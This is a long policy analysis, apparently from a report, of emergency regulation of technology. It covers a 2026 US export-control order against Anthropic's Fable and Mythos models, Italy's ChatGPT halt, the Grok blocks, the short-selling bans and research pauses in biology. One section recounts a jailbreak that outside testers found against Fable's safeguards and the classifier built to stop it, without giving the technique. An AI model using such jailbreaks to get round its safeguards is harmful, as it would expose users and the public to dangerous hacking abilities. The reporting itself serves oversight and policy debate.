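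One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a regulation on military intelligence, which lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person regardless of country. Commerce could reply that a narrower order could be evaded, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose online as a customer from anywhere. That argument is reasonable for unvetted users abroad but weak for Anthropic's own engineers.

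The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters via Dawn, 2026). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

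Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he reasoned that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This explains the procedure, but it does not obviously answer the House members, because a letter that relies on the emerging-technology provision may have to meet that provision's own conditions.

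### Whether a prompt is an export

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Export law is designed for items that cross a border. But when a user in Paris typed a prompt, Fable's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stayed on the company's servers, and the user received only text.

The law sometimes counts something as an export even though nothing leaves the country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, meaning that the foreign person learns something of the controlled technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model does not qualify, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the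 code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the original source.

The bureau's past advice also suggests that it lacked the power to control remote use. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, it told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has widely relied on this advice. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Many lawyers take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, but the bill is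 weaker evidence than the opinions because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

One plausible reply for Commerce was that access over time may give away much of what a model can do. A rival laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering object code, which the regulations do not treat as a release. The comparison is good but not perfect, because Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories extract abilities from its models in this way.

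The other reply is that a model's answers may be exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this definition arguably covers some of what a model writes. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could be an export even though the model never moved. But this theory would support a control on certain answers, whereas Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole and named no controlled item that they would help to build. To justify controlling whole models on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

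Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt, because the regulations don't cover software that a company has made widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible. But Anthropic would have had to argue that offering the public access to Fable amounted to distributing it, which is close to what Commerce was claiming.

The order therefore had a fairly strong legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights, but a weak one for the public. In November the bureau issued a rule on remote access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as covering advanced chips and servers that foreign customers reach through data centres in third countries, so the rule does not appear to settle whether a prompt to a model is an export.

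### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration presented the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way through Fable's safeguards to the full hacking abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

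Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It wrote on 12 June that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. The company also distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable in thousands of hours of trying.

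Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders need AI models to answer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether this particular technique gave attackers anything new, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison with other models and gave Moussouris the report. The government published no evidence. Unnamed sources told the news outlet Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company. Officials may also have worried more about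 what a more determined attacker would find next than about what Amazon had shown. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The two sides also disagreed about how responsive Anthropic had been. Officials complained that they could not reach Amodei on Friday because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this false, and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes of the first request. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, officials were judging the company's attitude as well as the risk of diversion, although the military-intelligence regulation covers only that risk.

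Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and an administration official said that no other model on the market posed the same threat. Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the order reflected a sincere security judgment or a grudge, even if the judgment was sound.

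### The models come back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 under the full restriction.

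Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable. This made some sense because Commerce could vet a list of companies that run critical infrastructure but not the public. But it also meant officials were now choosing, company by company, who could use a commercial product. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, at the government's request.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done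 its own analysis before the order, he pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view fairly, that answer is hard to reconcile with it, because the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards it had found unacceptable.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), objects that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had a client suing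 over the order, but its criticism matches the parts of the letter that reporters have quoted.

The commitments go beyond the requirements of the export law that led to them. That law did not require Anthropic to consult the government about models it had yet to build, but the company agreed to do so while it was losing customers under an order of doubtful legality. The agreement still stands, although the order is no longer in force.

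### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and it invoked a rule in a separate emergency-powers law that protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders. The suit was the first real chance for a court to decide whether a prompt is an export.

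No court has ruled on the reading of export law behind the order, so Commerce can use that reading again. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion no longer had an injury for a judge to stop. Anthropic had the most at stake and the best lawyers, but it did not sue. It was negotiating with the department it would have had to sue, and a few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

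Kessler has spoken openly about its value as a threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under Executive Order 14409, whose testing scheme is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the matter had said much the same to Axios in June, calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

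On 4 August, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine sets of questions and requested answers within 30 days (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real. They asked what standard a model has to meet, which legal powers the administration would rely on, and whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. They also asked how a company could see and rebut the evidence, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. Other questions concerned changes that officials request informally, under the implicit pressure of an export control. Such requests leave little for a court or journalist to examine later.

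The senators also worried that customers would move to Chinese models, which the US government cannot switch off. They pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This proves little, because share prices move for many reasons, but a business that lost its main software for 18 days without warning has an obvious motive to find a second supplier.

### The printed gun

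The State Department had tried something similar 13 years earlier. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted computer files that let anyone with a suitable 3D printer make a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The department then wrote to Wilson under the arms-export rules, which cover technical data about weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Its theory was that posting a file on the open internet counts as exporting it, because doing so discloses the file to foreigners. It told Wilson to treat the files as controlled and remove them from public view until it had decided whether the rules covered them.

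In both letters, officials applied a law about shipments to something on the internet and stopped it before the legal question was settled. The State Department's legal argument was stronger in one respect, because foreign users of the Liberator files received the actual design, which they could keep and copy, while foreign users of Fable received only its answers. But the files were also publications, so the department had to contend with the constitutional protection of free speech.

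A stretched export law works best on a service that one company controls, even though the word "export" fits that case worst. Wilson took the files down, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites and the government could not recall them. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening because it had never given out copies of the model.

The aftermath also shows that a restriction imposed "until further notice" can last for years. The State Department took about two years to decide that the Liberator files were controlled. Wilson's group sued in 2015. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction during the case, without deciding whether it was lawful. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the files be published, but a group of states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect. In 2020, seven years after the letter, the government moved most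 such files to the Commerce Department's list, with a specific rule for gun files posted online. Anthropic's 18 days were short by comparison, probably in large part because of the company's size and number of customers.

### What the courts now allow

American courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch statutes. For 40 years they followed *Chevron* (1984), under which a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. This made stretching easier, because old statutes are nearly always ambiguous about new technology. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they give the agency's reading only as much weight as they find it persuasive. They will usually be less persuaded by a reading that contradicts the agency's own earlier advice, as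 Commerce's did.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) added a separate obstacle. The Environmental Protection Agency had read the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act as letting it push the country's electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. It was suspicious of agencies finding sweeping new powers in old, little-used provisions, especially powers that Congress had considered granting but had not.

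Much of this would count against the June order. Commerce used the emerging-technology provision for the first time, to withdraw a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while a bill on remote access was pending in Congress. In the order's favor, an order to one company is much smaller than a plan for the national grid, and judges usually defer to the government on national security. Justice Kavanaugh noted in a 2025 opinion that the Court had not applied the West Virginia doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026 the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency-powers law does not let the president impose tariffs, so a link to foreign affairs no longer seems to fully protect an ambitious reading of a law.

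Export law also has its own protection from court challenges. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from that statute, including its provisions on judicial review. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on such exemptions when it threw out the states' challenge to the new rules on gun files. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or is wholly outside the agency's powers, but the Supreme Court has made the second argument very hard to win. A court hearing Legion's case might never have ruled on what "export" means.

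These limits constrain formal rules more than letters. An agency must publish its reasons for a rule, and the rule stays in force long enough for someone to challenge it. A private letter that lasts 18 days may no longer be in force by the first hearing. As courts narrow what agencies can do by rule, officials in a hurry have more reason to act by letter, because courts supervise letters least.

### The case for doing it anyway

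The best argument for stretching an existing law is that some harms would occur before a better law could be passed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, writes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". If Amazon really had found a way to reach the full abilities of Mythos, criminals could have used it over the weekend, and a rule that took even a year would have been useless. Commerce could use an existing power that afternoon and reverse the decision just as quickly, which meets Collingridge's test of easy correction better than most statutes do. Congress can also respond to an agency's interpretation of a law by writing a proper one, as it did for drones.

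Hoefer sets out two ways to decide when such a power is justified. Officials can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or they can treat the dangerous ability itself as enough. The first approach keeps controls rare, but it requires detailed, current knowledge of every rival model, which officials may get too late. The second is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. In June officials seem to have leaned towards the second, although one defended the order on the first approach's grounds, saying that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

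Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic had shared Fable with government testers before release and still lost it three days after launch.

The urgency that Friday was a better reason to issue some order than to issue this particular one. Commerce could have restricted only Fable, since nobody had reported a jailbreak of Mythos, whose users were vetted organisations repairing their own systems. It could have exempted Anthropic's staff from the start, as it did two weeks later. It could also have given the company its evidence in writing and set the restriction to expire on a fixed date unless Lutnick renewed it. None of these changes required a new law or would have stopped officials from acting that night.

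## Ordering a ban or a pause

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban for 18 days. Other regulators have openly banned or paused a technology, some for a few weeks and some for years. This appeals to officials in a hurry because they can tell a product's maker to wait before they know enough to write rules for it.

Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time. Officials can test whether the danger is real, and other people can protect themselves, for example by repairing the software that a new hacking tool would attack. A ban or pause also gives officials leverage, because a company that loses customers every day has a strong reason to negotiate.

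During a ban or pause, users lose a tool they may depend on and the company loses income. Some users find a way round the block or move to a less careful rival. The regulator may also learn less, since a product that nobody uses produces no complaints, accidents or evidence of benefit.

### When a pause pays

A pause is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real, times the loss that the pause would prevent, exceeds the daily cost of the pause times the number of days it lasts. In symbols, *p* × *L* > *c* × *d*. Officials are most likely to misjudge *L*, which includes only the harm that the pause itself prevents and may be much smaller than the whole harm. If the danger will be just as great when the pause ends, *L* is close to zero, however frightening the danger is.

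All the numbers in this example are invented. Officials think there is a 5 percent chance that a new AI model can break into hospital computers. Hospitals need ten days to repair their systems. Withdrawing the model costs its users and its maker €1 million a day.

| Length of pause | Loss averted if the danger is real | Expected benefit at a 5 percent chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | €60 million | €3 million | €5 million |
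| 10 days | €400 million | €20 million | €10 million |
| 30 days | €400 million | €20 million | €30 million |

Only the ten-day pause has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Few hospitals have finished their repairs when the five-day pause ends, and the last 20 days of the 30-day pause protect nobody. If half of the attackers could reach the model anyway, the benefits of the ten-day pause would only equal its drawbacks.

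Officials rarely know the chance of danger precisely, but they can calculate how high it must be to justify a pause. The ten-day pause costs €10 million and could avert €400 million in harm, so it is worth ordering if the chance is above 2.5 percent. Officials should repeat the calculation as they learn more. If tests on the fourth day lower the estimated chance to 1 percent, finishing the pause would avert at most €4 million in expected harm and cost another €6 million, so they should end it early.

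The test is limited because officials must put a price on harms such as a loss of privacy and add together costs and benefits that fall on different people. But it also requires them to say how waiting would help.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about it in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president, acting alone under an urgency procedure, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to the leak and also thought that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing kept children off the service.

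The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which was already in force when ChatGPT appeared. Its Article 58 lets an authority limit or ban data processing, temporarily or permanently. Because the GDPR applies to any company that handles personal data, the Garante did not have to decide whether a chatbot was a new kind of product. The order therefore stretched existing law much less than the Commerce Department's reading of "export" did. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

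OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. By 11 April the board had set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the halt suspended. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to give people in Italy online tools to object to that use and to have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely instead on their consent or its own "legitimate interest". It also had to make returning users state their age.

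The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, and it had to submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May and start carrying it out by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the halt began. OpenAI had published more information and given users new ways to opt out, some of them also available outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is probably right about the timing. Regulators in France, Spain and elsewhere opened investigations that spring without halting the service, and none obtained a comparable list of changes within a month. But those countries benefited from the changes Italy had obtained,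 so nobody can tell what they would have achieved alone.

Italy lost its leverage when the halt ended. OpenAI had met the conditions for restoring service to its Italian users, but the Garante said it never carried out an information campaign due in May 2023, after service had resumed. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. One of the violations it found concerned the missed campaign, though most dated from ChatGPT's launch.

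### The fine in court

OpenAI appealed, and the Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled both the fine and the publicity campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The GDPR gives a company with a base in the EU a single lead regulator, in the country of that base. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act for its own residents. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024. The Garante began its formal case against OpenAI three weeks before that recognition. It argued that it could still punish violations completed before the recognition, and that only continuing ones passed to Ireland.

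The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a case moves to the new lead regulator if the company sets up its European base before an authority has issued a final decision. In the court's view, the Garante had started its case lawfully but should have handed it over. PPC Land (2026) points out that other European authorities had sent their files to Ireland. By March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

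The judgment did not affect the emergency order of 2023, so Italy got lasting changes from a measure it had drawn up within ten days but nothing from a penalty that took another 19 months. A regulator who wants precedent should worry that neither the negotiated return nor the annulled fine produced a ruling on whether a company may train a model on personal data without asking, which was the most important question in the original order.

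### What the halt cost Italian programmers

Unlike most emergency measures, Italy's halt had a natural comparison group, because ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared their output in the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. They estimated the halt's effect as the change in Italian output minus the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences.

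Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on the overall quantity or quality of Italian output, though Italians did close fewer "issues", the reported bugs and requests attached to a project. The less experienced half of the sample, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to record any output, and then the effect shrank. Projects also accepted more of their proposed changes, and this result holds up best after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they struggled to spot, but acknowledge that the tool may simply have been a distraction.

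*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first draft of the 2024 paper, was more alarming. It reported within three weeks of the halt that Italian output had fallen by about 50 percent for two working days. That figure measured only how likely programmers were to publish a finished version of their software, which is a rare event, and the drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Total activity had not changed. The 2024 paper replaced the draft, using a larger sample and broader measures of output, but in April 2023 the draft was the best study available and would have misled officials about the halt's effect on output.

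Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index on the first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Use of its ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of its unlisted ones, which are harder for websites to block, rose by about 9 percent. Searches show only an interest in evasion, and nobody counted how many people got back into ChatGPT. Programmers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Bard, which were all still available in Italy, so the study measures the loss of one product, not of AI in general.

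*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week halt of ChatGPT to four weeks after it. The study found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, by 6.4 percent. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent. When ChatGPT came back, reviews, discussions and other exchanges of advice rose by 9.6 percent.

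The studies disagree most about beginners, who gained from losing ChatGPT in one and had the most to lose in the other. Bonabi and colleagues think the shorter study missed effects that build up over a whole cycle of design, coding and testing. This is plausible, and their longer window suits a month-long halt better, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to affect one country and not the others. Together, the studies suggest that the halt did Italian programmers little harm in the first week and perhaps reduced their public output by several percent over the month. Programmers rely on AI far more in 2026, so a similar halt now would probably do much more harm.

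The pause test remains incomplete because nobody has measured the harm that the halt averted. OpenAI had already collected its training data, and a month offline did not remove anyone's information from it. Most of the benefit came from the conditions for lifting the halt, so the halt was worthwhile only if Italians valued the new notices and controls more than a month of access to ChatGPT.

### Where leverage runs out

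In January 2026, three South-East Asian governments blocked Grok, the social network X's chatbot. Around the new year, users had been asking it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X two notices and concluded from the replies that the company was relying mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

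Officials did not need to estimate the chance of danger here, because the images were already circulating. But the blocks gave weak protection, since they hindered only people inside the three countries who did not use a VPN. Someone in another country could still make such an image of an Indonesian woman. As in Italy, the blocks were useful mostly for bargaining. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and all three governments had restored access by early February, after the company gave them assurances.

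The blocks deserve at most part of the credit, because Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations the same week, and X had more to lose in those markets. But the blocks showed that a government could act within days of the first complaints, while larger regulators were still gathering evidence.

A company that does not mind leaving a market has little reason to bargain. In January 2025 the Garante also banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, from processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes it to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. Such a ban may be a reasonable way to keep Italians' data from a company that ignores the regulator, but it is no longer a pause, because nothing is happening that would end it.

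Regulators can win more changes with less disruption by stopping a plan before it becomes a product. In June 2024 Meta agreed, after pressure from the Irish regulator, to postpone training AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The delay lasted almost a year. During that time, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI training, which then guided every authority in the EU. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical steps to remove identities from the data. The delay hurt Meta, but no user lost a service they already had, so the regulator could wait much longer than Italy could with ChatGPT.

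### The 2008 ban on short-selling

The best evidence on the effects of a ban or pause comes from financial regulation, because markets record every trade. The 2008 bans on short-selling are one example, though they were a response to panic rather than to a new technology. A short-seller borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return them, making a profit if the price has fallen. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the shares of other banks fell steeply and many people blamed short-sellers.

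Four days later the SEC banned most short sales of about 800 financial stocks. It used a standing emergency power that limited any such order to 30 days. The SEC let stock exchanges add companies to the list, which soon included General Motors and grew to nearly 1,000. The ban ended on 8 October, a few days after Congress passed a rescue plan for the banks.

Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, compared the banned stocks with similar ones the SEC left alone. Short-selling of large companies on the banned list fell by about 77 percent, as intended, but trading in their shares became markedly worse. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, single trades moved prices further, and prices swung more within the day. The effects were small for the smaller companies on the list.

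Banned stocks rose when the ban began, but the government's plan to rescue the banks became public at almost the same time. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang separated the two effects by looking at stocks added to the ban list later, after the news of the rescue. Those stocks did not rise comparably, which suggests that the rescue, not the ban, had raised prices.

*Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) made a wider comparison, covering more than 16,000 stocks in some 30 countries. Rules differed between countries during the crisis, and those that banned short-selling did so on different dates and for different stocks. The bans made shares harder to trade and prices slower to reflect news, especially bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly those of US financial stocks, where the rescue again makes the effect of the ban hard to isolate. The damage to trading was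 worst among small companies, the reverse of the American result. Both studies found that the bans raised the cost of trading without stopping the fall in prices.

Under the pause test, the danger in September 2008 was close to certain and enormous. The ban still failed, because short-sellers were not the main cause of the fall and stopping them prevented little of the loss. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC when it issued the ban, said at the end of the year that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the agency would not impose one again. The SEC did not ban short-selling in the crash of March 2020, but France, Italy, Spain and several other European countries did, although Beber and Pagano had published their study of the earlier bans seven years before.

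### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning genetic material joined from different organisms. They had no legal power to enforce this, but researchers complied, partly because the field was small and its leading members had signed. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

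The NIH created the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the general pause with laboratory precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. It began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the early fears had been too great.

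Critics fairly object that scientists with a stake in the research made most of the decisions and confined the agenda to laboratory safety. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied, and in the summer of 1976 it imposed its own pause on the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also appointed a panel of residents, most with no scientific training, to study the issue. After hearing from both sides for several months, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance to do so in February 1977. People who are not experts can evidently learn about a technical issue during a pause if they are given enough time and can hear from witnesses.

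In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make certain respiratory viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and the NIH eventually exempted about half of the projects.

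During the pause, the government commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits, held public meetings and asked a standing advisory board for recommendations, which arrived in May 2016. But the pause continued until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. The process took more than three years, whereas the NIH guidelines came less than two years after Berg's letter.

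| | 1974 pause | 2014 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who called it | Leading scientists | The White House |
| Whom it bound | Anyone willing to comply | Recipients of federal money |
| Exemptions | None formally; most research continued | Case by case, for about half the projects |
| Planned end | A meeting within months | A new policy, with no date |
| What followed | Public guidelines, later relaxed | Case-by-case review, largely behind closed doors |

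The 2014 pause also settled less. The new procedure sent only a handful of projects to the department's reviewers, who did not publish their deliberations. GAO reported in 2023 that the department had not given its funding agencies a clear standard for deciding which projects to refer. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. In May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, a deadline they missed.

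The subject explains part of the difference. Experience soon showed that most recombinant DNA work was safe, but experience can't show how often a rare, catastrophic accident will happen. The scientists of 1974 also largely agreed on what they needed to find out, while virologists in 2014 disagreed about whether the disputed experiments were useful at all. Further study could not easily settle that disagreement.

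### Why some pauses taught more than others

Berg and his colleagues began their pause with a letter that also planned its end, by asking for a committee and a meeting to answer the questions they raised. Meta's delay was similar because the Irish regulator put a specific question to a body that had to answer it. The Garante's halt led to a deal quickly because OpenAI knew which seven things it had to do, but by then officials mostly knew what they wanted and were learning little about ChatGPT.

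An end date is useful, but it does not ensure that officials learn anything from a ban. The SEC's ban expired on time, which limited the damage, but the commission had not set a question to answer while it lasted, and economists answered one only years later. A recurring end date does not guarantee a fresh look either. Every year since 2015, Congress has renewed a budget rider that blocks US trials of edited embryos. The virus-research pause involved plenty of study but had no date by which the study had to produce a decision. Officials need both a question to study and a deadline for deciding, and the deadline should be soon enough to put pressure on the people doing the study.

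Where the danger allows, officials who pause only some uses, or some regions first, will learn more about the effects than those who pause everything, because they will have something to compare the pause with. Researchers could measure the effects of the Italian halt because France and Spain kept ChatGPT, and those of the short-selling ban because the SEC left most stocks alone.

These comparisons measured how the stops hurt users and traders, but they could test the promised benefit only in the 2008 case, where share prices were public. No such record exists for a privacy violation or a break-in that did not happen. To learn what a pause is averting, officials have to test the dangerous product themselves while the public cannot use it.

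## Summoning companies and making deals with them

Officials who cannot order companies to stop, or would rather not, can ask them to. They call the companies to a meeting, describe the danger and seek promises. Such a meeting, or convening, can happen within days because officials don't have to issue a rule or settle whether an old statute covers the new technology. They usually get a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own.

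Companies agree to these deals often for more than one reason. They may fear that refusing will bring something worse. They may want to be able to say they followed official advice if something later goes wrong. Or they may already want the change but be unable to make it alone. Promises that suit the companies can last without much supervision, but those made out of fear tend to weaken once officials turn to other business.

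### Fourteen dealers and a backlog of faxes

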